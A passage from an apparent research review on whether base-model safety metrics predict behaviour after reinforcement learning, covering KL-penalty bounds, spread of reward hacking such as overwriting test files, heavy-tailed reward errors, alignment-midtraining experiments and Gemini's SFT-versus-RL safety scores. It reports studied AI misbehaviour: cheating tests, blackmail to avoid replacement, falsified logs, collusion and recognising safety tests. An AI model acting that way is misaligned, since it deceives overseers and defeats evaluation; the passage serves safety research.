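(The RL rows start from the original rates, not from the rates after SFT.)

The ranking changes twice as β falls. Above about 0.54, the penalty is strong enough to preserve the original ranking. Between about 0.54 and 0.084, the ranking reverses because model B started with a hundred times more of the rewarded behaviour. Below 0.084, both models misbehave on almost every prompt where misbehaviour is rewarded, so their starting rates there no longer matter, and model B is again safer because it misbehaves less on the other prompts. A developer who tested the metric only at β = 1 and β = 0.05 would find the ranking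 correct both times and could wrongly conclude that it holds in between.

A developer could fix this by scoring the prompts where the grader rewards misbehaviour separately from the rest, but not by recalibrating the average score. To separate the prompts, the developer has to know in advance which ones those are, and a developer who knew that could often repair the grader instead.

### What a measured KL distance rules out

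A developer may not know how the reward affects a behaviour but may have measured how far training moved the model. This distance alone limits how common any behaviour can have become. Sorting responses into two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that do not, can only lower the KL divergence. If the behaviour's rate goes from q to p, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(new model‖old model).

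If a behaviour has a base rate of 0.1% and the KL distance is 0.1 nats, its probability p after reward optimisation can be at most about 3.75%. This limit holds for any reward and for every behaviour with that base rate, including ones nobody thought to test for.

| KL distance (nats) | Highest possible rate from a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.75% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 80% |
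| 6.9 or more | 100% |

The limit is useful only when the distance is small. A distance of about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000, is enough to make a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain. Starting from a lower base rate doesn't help much, because at 0.1 nats a behaviour with a base rate of 0.01% can still rise to about 2.3%.

These distances refer to whole responses. If a training log gives an average per token, the developer has to multiply it by the response length, and 0.001 nats per token over 5,000 tokens is already 5 nats. The distance is also an average over prompts, so 0.1 nats may mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others. The ceiling still holds for the overall rate, but the misbehaviour could have become certain on that one prompt in a hundred. The ceiling also doesn't cover kinds of prompts on which nobody measured the KL.

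### A behaviour has to occur before RL can reward it

The formula adjusts the probabilities of all responses at once, whereas a training run updates the model using only the responses it samples. If a behaviour occurs in 0.01% of responses and each step samples 256 responses, the chance that it appears in a given step is 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶, or about 2.5%, so it first appears after about 40 steps on average. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses, the chance per step is 92%. For one that occurs in one in a million, the chance is under 0.03%, and the average wait is about 3,900 steps.

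Chance has the most influence on whether a rare behaviour is sampled when runs are short. At 256 rollouts a step, about 28% of 50-step runs would never sample a behaviour whose rate stayed at its starting value of 0.01%, so two runs with identical settings could end differently. Over 2,604 steps, the length of one RLVR stage in the OLMo 2 1B reproduction, the same rate would produce about 67 examples. Even one example can have a strong effect. If seven of eight responses to a prompt fail and the eighth passes by exploiting the tests, subtracting the group's average reward gives the exploit +0.875 and each failure only −0.125.

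*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) states the sampling limit as a theorem, which it credits to earlier work. Under standard sampling and updates, a correct response that is too improbable to show up within the rollout budget is still too improbable after training. But the theorem applies to individual responses, and a safety metric usually covers a whole class of them. A model might have a million ways to edit a test file, each far too rare to expect in the rollouts, that together make up 1% of its responses. RL would soon sample one of them, and an update that favours it can also favour similar responses, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

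A rare behaviour can also lose ground after training has found it, even if it earns the most. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a (reward minus the current average), they prove that

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

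Reward optimisation weights each outcome's advantage, which is its reward minus the average, by the outcome's current probability. Suppose a trick always earns 1 but starts with a probability of 0.01%, while honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and start at 50%, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is about 0.4, so the advantage is 0.6 for the trick and 0.4 for honest attempts. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.00006 for the trick and 0.2 for honest attempts, which is more than 3,000 times as large. At first, the trick therefore becomes less common relative to honest attempts, despite its higher reward.

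Hacking that starts out rare may still become common later in training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates the same two rewards, 0.8 for faithful work and 1 for hacking. When hacking starts out rare, the simulated model learns faithful work first. Once it works faithfully nearly all the time, it can earn more only by hacking, and with enough further training it switches. With small batches and large steps, some runs sample a hack early and learn it straight away, even from starting points that look safe when every update uses exact averages. In this model, a low starting rate thus delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, so a safety metric could look much better after a short RL run than after a long one. Geodesic presents these simulations as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

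### Behaviour that spreads from one prompt to another

The derivation treated each prompt separately. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding a behaviour on some prompts can change how the model responds to others where that behaviour is not rewarded.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology to follow traits that nobody intended to reward. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of a response, and s a score for some trait of that response, such as flattery. The change in the trait's average level is

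ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two. A trait therefore grows whenever responses that have it gain probability, whatever the reason. Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user, and that 60% of these pass the grader against 50% of the rest. Keeping only the passing responses raises flattery to 11.8%, although the grader never looked for it. A trait that no response shows has zero covariance with anything and cannot grow this way.

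Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it for 100 updates on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every hint in an evaluation where all the hints were wrong. Estimates from the equation closely matched this increase in hint-following. A formula applied to each prompt separately would predict less hint-following, because following the hint would have earned no reward on the evaluation questions. The models learned to follow hints from training questions on which the hints were often right.

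*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the formula on a problem small enough to compute every probability exactly. A tiny transformer answered 64 multiplication questions, and the grader accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer to each. Before RL, the accepted wrong answer had 12.8% of the total probability of the two accepted answers, averaged over questions. Both accepted answers earned the same reward, so this share should stay at 12.8% at the KL-penalised optimum for any β.

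When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one question, training without a penalty cut the share to 2.5%. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, though the ten runs varied too much to distinguish this from no change. At the next larger learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared weights. Training on a question that rejects a wrong answer lowers that answer's probability on every question, while training on one that accepts it raises the probability. When each question had its own copy of the model, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer no longer affected the result.

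If large models behave similarly, a trick that works on nearly every task, such as overwriting the test file, would spread more readily than a loophole in one test, even when both start at the same rate. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because their model has about 100,000 parameters and gives two-character answers. In the setting where each wrong answer worked on one question, a penalty of β = 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level, as the formula predicts. Training without the penalty had nearly eliminated wrong answers, so adding it lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

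### Penalties close to zero

Many current recipes use a smaller KL penalty than any in the tables above. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 at β = 0.001 and notes that DAPO, a widely used RL algorithm, has no penalty. Olmo 3 also had none. At β = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the odds multiplier is exp(1000), which is effectively infinite. The optimum must score at least as well as the starting model, so with rewards between 0 and 1 its KL distance cannot exceed 1/β. At β = 1 this bound limits a 0.1% behaviour to 22%, but at β = 0.001 it permits 1,000 nats, which doesn't limit the behaviour at all.

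Training can also be less restrained than the value of β suggests. GRPO, which DAPO builds on, divides the scores in each group of responses by their standard deviation. If one response in eight passes, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so a reward gap of 1 becomes a gap of about 3. Some recipes also periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as Huang, Wu and colleagues do, following DeepSeek-R1. If training reaches the optimum between replacements, the multipliers compound. Two rounds at β = 0.2 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1. They raise the rate of a behaviour from 0.01% to 69%, compared with 1.5% after a single round at β = 0.2.

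As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with all failing responses removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. This preserves the starting model's mix of successful responses, but a real model may be unable to match it. In Dymetman's example, there are five possible responses, and the filtered model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model stays close to this mix but is correct only 93% of the time. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of its probability. For β below about 0.06, the objective favours the second candidate, because its five extra points of accuracy outweigh its larger KL distance. If the model can do no better than these two candidates, weakening the penalty makes it less varied instead of bringing it closer to the filtered model.

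d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this loss of variety with problems that have several correct answers and a program that can tell them apart. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of task with three RL algorithms. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same problem were more likely to be the same after training than before. On Python problems, the model originally solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one of the algorithms only 22. Their analysis also shows why lost variety is hard to recover: as one way of solving a problem becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a rollout and its expected effect on the weights approach zero.

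RL can nearly eliminate a misbehaviour that appeared in 2% of base-model responses if other behaviours succeed more often. It can eliminate a desirable habit, such as admitting that a task is beyond the model, in the same way. In both cases the base-model metric mispredicts the trained model's behaviour, but only in the second is the model worse than the developer expected.

Raising β to an ordinary value may not prevent the loss. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until just before its performance on unseen problems began to fall, then continued with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, using that checkpoint as the reference model. Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. They attribute the decline to the direction of the KL penalty, which penalises a model for producing responses to which the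 reference model assigns low probability, but barely penalises it for no longer producing responses that the reference model gives.

When the KL penalty is close to zero, the length of the run and the size of the updates largely determine how far the model moves from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that even in earlier RL from human feedback, explicit penalties made little difference compared with stopping once the KL distance reached a set threshold. At the same distance, the penalties produced more measured reward but no more of the quality the reward was supposed to capture.

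### Rewards with extreme errors

The derivation also assumed that Z is finite, which is always true when rewards have an upper limit, such as when a program gives a reward of 0 or 1. A learned reward model could in principle give some responses enormously inflated scores, and a KL penalty may then fail altogether.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the measured reward into true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, with a heavy-tailed error, some models at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting model achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with no more true quality than it has.

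Suppose the chance that the error in a response's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. Raising their rate to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million are a billion times rarer still, but they need to occur in only one response in 100,000 to add the same 10 points, which requires about 0.0003 nats. More extreme errors therefore give the same gain in reward for less KL divergence. If the error were instead light-tailed, with a chance of exp(−t) of exceeding t, either change would require about 10 nats.

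This would mean that a model could stay very close to its starting point on average and still, once in 100,000 responses, do something bizarre that the reward model gives a very high score. A safety metric based on typical responses would never detect it.

Current reward models do not seem to have this flaw. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 continuations written by a chat model, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would score too highly. Using the best of these inputs in 1% of responses would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But their reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which they think is probably false in practice. RLVR avoids the heavy-tail problem because its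 reward is bounded, but it still faces the ordinary danger shown in the first table, where a flaw worth a single point is enough.

### Why RL may still move a model less than SFT

RL moved models less in KL than SFT did in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, even though the evidence above suggests that RL is the more disruptive kind of training. SFT differs from RL in that its examples come from outside the model and it does not lower the probability of bad responses. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers compared four training methods that covered every combination of these two features. The two methods that trained on the model's own responses moved it less, whether or not they also penalised bad responses, so the source of the training text accounts for the smaller shift.

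A toy version of the experiment supports this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. SFT on the correct labelling closest to the original network caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. So SFT can cause as little forgetting as RL when its examples resemble what the model would have written itself, and checking a safety metric under that kind of SFT may be an unusually easy test.

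Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards and under idealised conditions, RL converges to the model closest to the starting point among those that always succeed. When a model can represent every distribution, this is Dymetman's filtered model. The results of Li and colleagues show how training with shared weights can produce a different model. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models.

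Even where the theorem holds, the closest successful model will misbehave if every successful model does. If the only way to pass on a prompt is to trick the tests, and the starting model does so 0.01% of the time, then the closest model that always passes is one that always tricks the tests, at a distance of 9.2 nats on that prompt. If one training prompt in a hundred is like this, these prompts add only 0.09 nats to the average distance. An SFT run that changes the model's tone on every prompt could easily move it further on average without making it cheat. RL can therefore change the model less than SFT on average but far more on the few prompts where the grader has a flaw, and most base-model safety metrics do not single out those prompts.

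## The same alignment documents under two training recipes

Two teams have trained language models on the same kind of documents about AI and then post-trained them differently. Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a similar experiment with SFT and RLVR. Comparing the two is one way to check whether a difference between base models that lasts through SFT also lasts through RL. However, the teams also used different models, amounts of text and evaluations.

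### Four models with different documents about AI

Web text contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict such text may predict the same behavior when a prompt casts it as an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They tested the idea by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion.

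The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary data. For the filtered model, the researchers used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, along with texts on topics such as hostile robots. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The last two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus roughly 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AI takes the misaligned action in the documents for the "misalignment upsampled" model and the aligned action in those for the "alignment upsampled" model.

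The researchers built these documents around their own test. Of the 4,174 scenario questions, 2,671 come from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these they generated about 2,800 documents in each direction, in forms such as news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

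| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

Adding alignment documents had a far larger effect than removing discussion of AI, and the effect extended to the textbook questions. Adding misalignment documents had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so rates of 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency toward either option. The options are easy to tell apart. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

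### The worst base model overtook two others

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed the recipe for Olmo 3's instruction version but left out the RL stage. SFT used about 2.15 million conversations, and DPO used more than 250,000 pairs of responses. Both included safety examples, but these mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. The table gives the rates on the article questions. For the last column, the conversation opens with the instruction "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant."

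| Model | Base | After SFT and DPO | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The main result held after post-training. With the added instruction, the alignment-upsampled model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. A developer deciding whether to add the alignment documents would have made the right choice from the base model's scores.

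The misalignment upsampled model went from worst to second best after post-training, which involved no RL. It then had a lower misalignment rate than both the unfiltered and the filtered model under all four system prompts tested, and on the textbook questions too. A developer choosing between it and the unfiltered model by their base scores would have picked the unfiltered one, and ended up with a model that chooses the misaligned action about 60% more often. Four of the six pairs of models were in the same order before and after post-training, and Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.4.

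Tice and colleagues suggest that exposing a model to a lot of undesirable behaviour early in training makes it represent that behaviour more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. They draw on earlier findings that including some toxic text in pretraining can make the final model safer.

Other models in the same study give this explanation some support. The researchers also added the misalignment documents late, either during midtraining only or in a further billion tokens of training after it. These models had worse base scores, 67% and 74%, and with the added instruction both still scored about 43% after post-training, well above the unfiltered model's 34%. So the reversal occurred only in the model trained on misalignment documents throughout pretraining. However, that model was also trained on about ten times as many of these documents, so timing may not be the reason.

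Two other facts count against the explanation. The safety examples in post-training did not target deception or power-seeking, so it is unclear what would have suppressed them. The misalignment upsampled model's rate had also dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup to explain the drop. They trained each model only once, and the upsampled models received their data in a different order. The published error bars, of about one or two percentage points, cover variation between prompt versions but not between training runs, so the reversal could be specific to one run.

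### Sorting good from bad, but not good from better

The study post-trained eleven base models, including the late-insertion models and versions built on filtered data. Across all eleven, Spearman's correlation between the base score and the final score with the added instruction is about 0.79. This is high enough to be useful, but it comes almost entirely from the gap between the six models with alignment documents and the five without. Among the six, the correlation is about −0.1, so the base score did not predict which would finish best.

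An unfiltered model that received the alignment documents in the last billion tokens of training had the lowest base rate, 0.9%, but rose to 9.4% after post-training. The model that received alignment documents throughout training started at 9.2% and finished at 9.3%. SFT and DPO alone thus erased a tenfold difference between the two base models. The researchers attribute such increases to the mismatch between their documents, which deal with loss of control, and the safety examples in post-training, which deal with misuse.

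Recalibration could correct for post-training pulling extreme rates towards the middle, but it could not move the misalignment upsampled model below the unfiltered one. These base scores would have worked well for discarding the worst data mixtures, but only about as well as random choice for picking among several good ones.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the differences would survive more SFT. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and each model's misalignment rate stayed close to its level after post-training. They then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, which earlier work had shown can make a model broadly misaligned. All four models became broadly misaligned, and no choice of pretraining data gave consistent protection.

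### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI made three versions of a model that had been through standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one version on 230,000 of the alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misalignment documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The three versions performed about equally well on tests of science and programming.

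The team then ran three groups of evaluations, each less closely related to the documents than the last, and let the model reason before answering or acting.

| Evaluations | Alignment against misalignment documents | Changes during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario questions | Alignment documents better | Flat or slightly worse; with misalignment documents, better and then worse |
| Chat (seven tests) | Similar on five; one test favoured each side | Better on all tests except blackmail |
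| Agentic tasks | No consistent difference | Varied by test |

On the scenario questions, which came from the earlier study, the version with alignment documents did best, the version with no documents came second, and the version with misalignment documents did worst, as expected. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than in the earlier study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions.

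The seven chat tests were more varied. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that the researchers had selected because they reliably drew deceptive replies from models. The researchers sampled a new reply to each and had another model check the reasoning behind it for deception. Other tests measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, willingness to remove safety checks, and answers to questions about the model's own goals. The kind of document made little difference on five of the seven tests. Of the other two, the version with alignment documents did better on a test in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the version with misalignment documents did better on a benchmark of difficult decisions about human well-being in areas such as health, law and engineering.

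Both versions trained with documents did at least as well as the version without them on every chat test, and clearly better on the two tests where the document versions differed from each other. This suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. But the version without documents received no other text in their place, so some of the advantage might come from the additional training rather than the subject. A fourth version trained on 340 million tokens about something else would have shown whether it did.

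The agentic tasks included a set of Apollo Research tests for covert rule-breaking and programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The version with alignment documents scored best on tests of collusion between AI agents and of falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved verifying a long document. The three versions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the agentic tests.

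On many of these tests, misalignment documents sometimes led to better behaviour than alignment documents. OpenAI says it has no good explanation, but tentatively suggests, much as Tice and colleagues do, that documents about misbehaviour make the subject more salient, so the model then learns good behaviour from RL more quickly. This is harder to believe of a recipe without safety training, because a program that checks mathematics answers does not obviously reward good behaviour. The result could also be due to chance, since the team trained each version once and compared the three on many tests. The documents may also have taught the models to recognise safety tests, which OpenAI leaves for future work to check.

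### What differs between the two studies

A clean test of transport would change only the post-training recipe. Between these two studies almost everything changed.

| | Study with SFT and DPO | Study with SFT and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| When the documents came | Throughout base training; late in some versions | Between pretraining and post-training |
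| Tokens of documents | About 5.5 billion; 500 million in late versions | About 340 million |
| Other text alongside them | Yes | No |
| Safety data in post-training | Yes, mainly on misuse | None |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Furthest evaluation | Personality questionnaires | Agentic tasks |
| Training runs per version | One | One |

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest when they are matched where possible. OpenAI added its documents after pretraining, so the fairest comparison is with the models to which Tice and colleagues added documents during midtraining only. Without a system prompt, those models chose the misaligned action 45% of the time with misalignment documents and 24% with alignment documents, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. OpenAI found the same ranking after RL. The surprising reversal, in which misalignment documents produced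 a better model than no added documents, occurred when documents were added throughout pretraining, which OpenAI did not test.

For questions close to the documents, the effect went in the same direction under a recipe with RL. It was smaller, but that is weak evidence about RL. A stronger model that reasons before answering will usually recognise the misaligned option, as GPT-5.2 did, and when every version scores well, the documents can make little difference. The shorter exposure to the documents could also have shrunk the gap.

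OpenAI left out safety data to measure the effect of midtraining more cleanly. But developers rarely release a model without safety training, so the result applies to a recipe few of them would use for a product. Safety training might build on a good starting point or make it redundant.

### Erased by RL, or never there

OpenAI's agentic result has two possible explanations. RL may have erased a difference that the documents had made, in which case a developer has to protect that difference during RL or repeat the alignment training afterwards. Or the documents may never have affected behaviour on tasks so unlike them. The result would then have been the same after SFT alone, and the developer would need other documents.

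OpenAI finds some truth in both. It reports in its summary that the harm from misalignment documents tends to disappear with reasoning training, and that the effect of both kinds of document fades with distance from the midtraining data.

The results on the scenario questions favour distance from the documents as the explanation. After the same amount of RL, the same models still differed on questions close to the documents but no longer differed on agentic tasks. If RL had removed the documents' effect in general, the difference on the questions should have disappeared too.

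Tice and colleagues, whose recipe included no RL, also found that the effect was narrow. Their base models hardly differed on a standard personality questionnaire covering traits such as openness and agreeableness. The models did differ on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but SFT and DPO removed most of that difference. When the researchers replaced the documents built around their test questions with fiction about kind and reliable AI characters, the effect was much weaker. They suspect that much of the original documents' success came from their similarity to the test.

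None of this rules out erasure on agentic tasks. RL changes behaviour most where the reward applies, and the RL in this recipe rewarded passing coding tests. It could have erased a difference in how the versions approach programming problems while barely changing their answers to multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs. RL may also have little effect on safety scores. Google, for example, found that its Gemini models had similar scores with and without it.

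Testing the three versions on the agentic tasks after SFT and after RL would help separate the explanations. A gap at the start of RL that closes by the end would suggest erasure, while no gap at the start would suggest distance. A practical weakness of this test is that before RL, a model may be too poor at long tasks to have any opportunity to misbehave in them.

Anthropic trained models on documents about the specification that describes how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on simple one-turn conversations that showed the desired conduct. The models' behaviour in complex agentic situations improved. Better documents, or some alignment fine-tuning after them, can therefore at least partly overcome the distance between the documents and agentic tasks. OpenAI's recipe had no such fine-tuning.

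### The same midtraining under SFT and RL

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They put the same midtrained models through either SFT or RL on one task, assigning trading runs to crews in an invented world. One set of midtraining documents describes AI dispatchers who follow a charter, whose rules share work fairly and never mention price. Another describes dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained the models on cases where both approaches lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two approaches lead to different choices.

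The training cases give no reason to prefer either approach, so the models' choices on the test cases reflect midtraining and how post-training generalises. After SFT on 8,192 such cases, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had described the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if they had described saving money.

The comparison with RL used a smaller Gemma model. After SFT, charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34% compared with a control model. After RL without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8%, and every model in this condition ended up choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. An SFT experiment would have greatly overestimated the documents' effect under this RL recipe.

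This result alone cannot show whether RL removed a leaning towards the charter or failed to bring it out as SFT had. The researchers had a measurement from before RL only for the condition where the models reasoned first. In that condition, the charter documents had a moderate effect before RL, and 256 steps of RL reduced it slightly.

The models' reasoning showed that they had kept the information. They often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or disregarded them.

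A small change to the SFT data had a larger effect than the switch to RL. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 training cases (2%) with ones whose example response chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. The large model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. About 45,000 tokens of conflicting examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. So two recipes that both count as "SFT on the dispatch task" can differ more in their effects than an SFT recipe and an RL recipe.

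The two versions of the large model, with and without the conflicting examples, gave similar answers in chat. Both described the rules correctly, and their answers were about equally likely to state a preference for following them over making a profit. The two versions would have scored the same on a questionnaire, even though one broke the charter in most of its decisions. The scenario questions in the two earlier studies are closer to this kind of questionnaire than to the dispatch task.

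Baines and colleagues also tested behaviour that the SFT examples didn't cover. In one experiment, the SFT examples now all showed the model following the charter, but covered only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining on the full charter raised correct choices under the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the large model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effect shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions, so even without RL, describing a behaviour was a weak substitute for demonstrating it. In a second setting, an invented version of the Python programming language, SFT made models less likely to apply rules missing from the SFT examples.

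The evidence is limited because the dispatch task is much simpler than real agentic work and most results come from a single run. To compare SFT with RL, the team trained the charter model on 190 million tokens and the control on 50 million. They also added the weight changes from midtraining to a model that had already been post-trained, whereas a developer would midtrain first and post-train afterwards. According to their survey of other work, Anthropic has found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution can last through RL, so erosion is not inevitable.

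### Geodesic's stress tests under RL

Geodesic Research, the non-profit in Cambridge, England, that ran the original study, responded by focusing its work on RL. It now regards long RL training on capabilities as possibly the most important source of misalignment, and is asking how much a good starting point can do to prevent it. It plans to prepare large open base models with different midtraining and early SFT data, put them through the kind of agentic RL that developers use for products, and see which preparations still work afterwards. A good preparation would keep a model from trying misaligned strategies, and would limit how far they spread if RL rewarded them anyway.

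The group has mostly stopped training models from scratch. Its earlier results suggested that midtraining provides most of the benefit, and starting from an existing base model lets it use much larger models. It usually uses Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. Using this model would remove the difference in scale from a future comparison with OpenAI's experiment. According to Geodesic's Young, the group intends to measure how well a model resists "proto-training gaming", an early form of doing whatever training rewards because it is rewarded. The group expects RL to favour this behaviour.

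The first results to include RL came in September 2026, from simple conversations rather than agentic tasks. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine misbehaviour to a special context. They midtrained Nemotron on documents about AIs that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well outside it. They then trained the model to give harmful advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

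Under SFT, the method worked fairly well. Midtraining on a mixture of three kinds of unsafe behaviour (risky advice, rogue AI behaviour, and misuse by people) lowered the rate of harmful advice from 49% to 21%, and the average rate on six broader tests of misalignment from 41% to 17%. Midtraining on only one of the three also helped. Documents in which the quarantine mode merely makes the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge helped too, but less.

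The researchers then replaced SFT with RL, using a second model to reward dangerous advice. Without any protection, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. The mixture of all three behaviours kept it near zero outside the quarantine mode in every run. The documents about a single behaviour slowed the spread of misalignment but did not reliably prevent it, and those about baking and the bridge did not work. A developer who tested these sets of documents only under SFT would have seen them all help, but only the mixture worked consistently under RL.

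Whether the method beat its main rival, inoculation prompting, also depended on the recipe. Inoculation prompting needs no midtraining. During training on bad data, the developer tells the model that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, and leaves this instruction out afterwards. Under SFT, inoculation prompting prevented harmful advice better than the quarantine documents and did about as well on the broader tests. Under RL that rewarded only dangerous advice, the mixture of documents protected more consistently against broader misalignment. When RL also rewarded following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

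O'Brien and colleagues saw large differences between RL runs with the same settings, especially in when misbehaviour began to rise sharply, much as in Geodesic's simulations. This variation matters for every comparison in OpenAI's experiment, which had one run per version. The SFT results of O'Brien and colleagues also depended on the model and the amount of training text. The method failed on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. More documents did not always help. The 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful advice 26% of the time after training on 300 million tokens of documents and 38% of the time after 1.8 billion.

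## Gemini's safety scores before and after reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that a safety measurement can still hold after RL comes from *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared each result with the production model, which had also gone through RL and any other later training. The team describes the two sets of scores as "remarkably similar" and concludes, to its surprise, that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

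### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the model received | What the team counted |
|---|---|---|
| ODCV benchmark | Agentic tasks that set ethics against pressure to perform | Misaligned conduct |
| Alignment dilemmas | Single prompts adapted from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model recognised a test |
| Refusals | Harmful prompts, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers to the former, refusals of the latter |
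| Reward hacking | A programming problem to optimise, with a timing script the model could not edit | Attempts that cheated in any way |
| User prompts | 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio | Several unwanted behaviours, in the reasoning and the answers |

The similarity held across the whole set of tests, and the team notes no exceptions. The reward hacking result is the most striking, because a model could learn during RL that cheating earns reward. The team does not extend its claim to other model families and warns that future versions of Gemini may differ.

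### A later version of the same model

These results support measuring safety right after SFT instead of waiting for RL to finish, since both models' earlier scores were close in value to their final ones. But the team compared each model after SFT with a later version of itself, so the results do not show whether a base-model metric would rank different models correctly. Scoring both pretrained Gemini models would not have settled this, because two models give only one pair to rank, and a random guess would order that pair correctly half the time.

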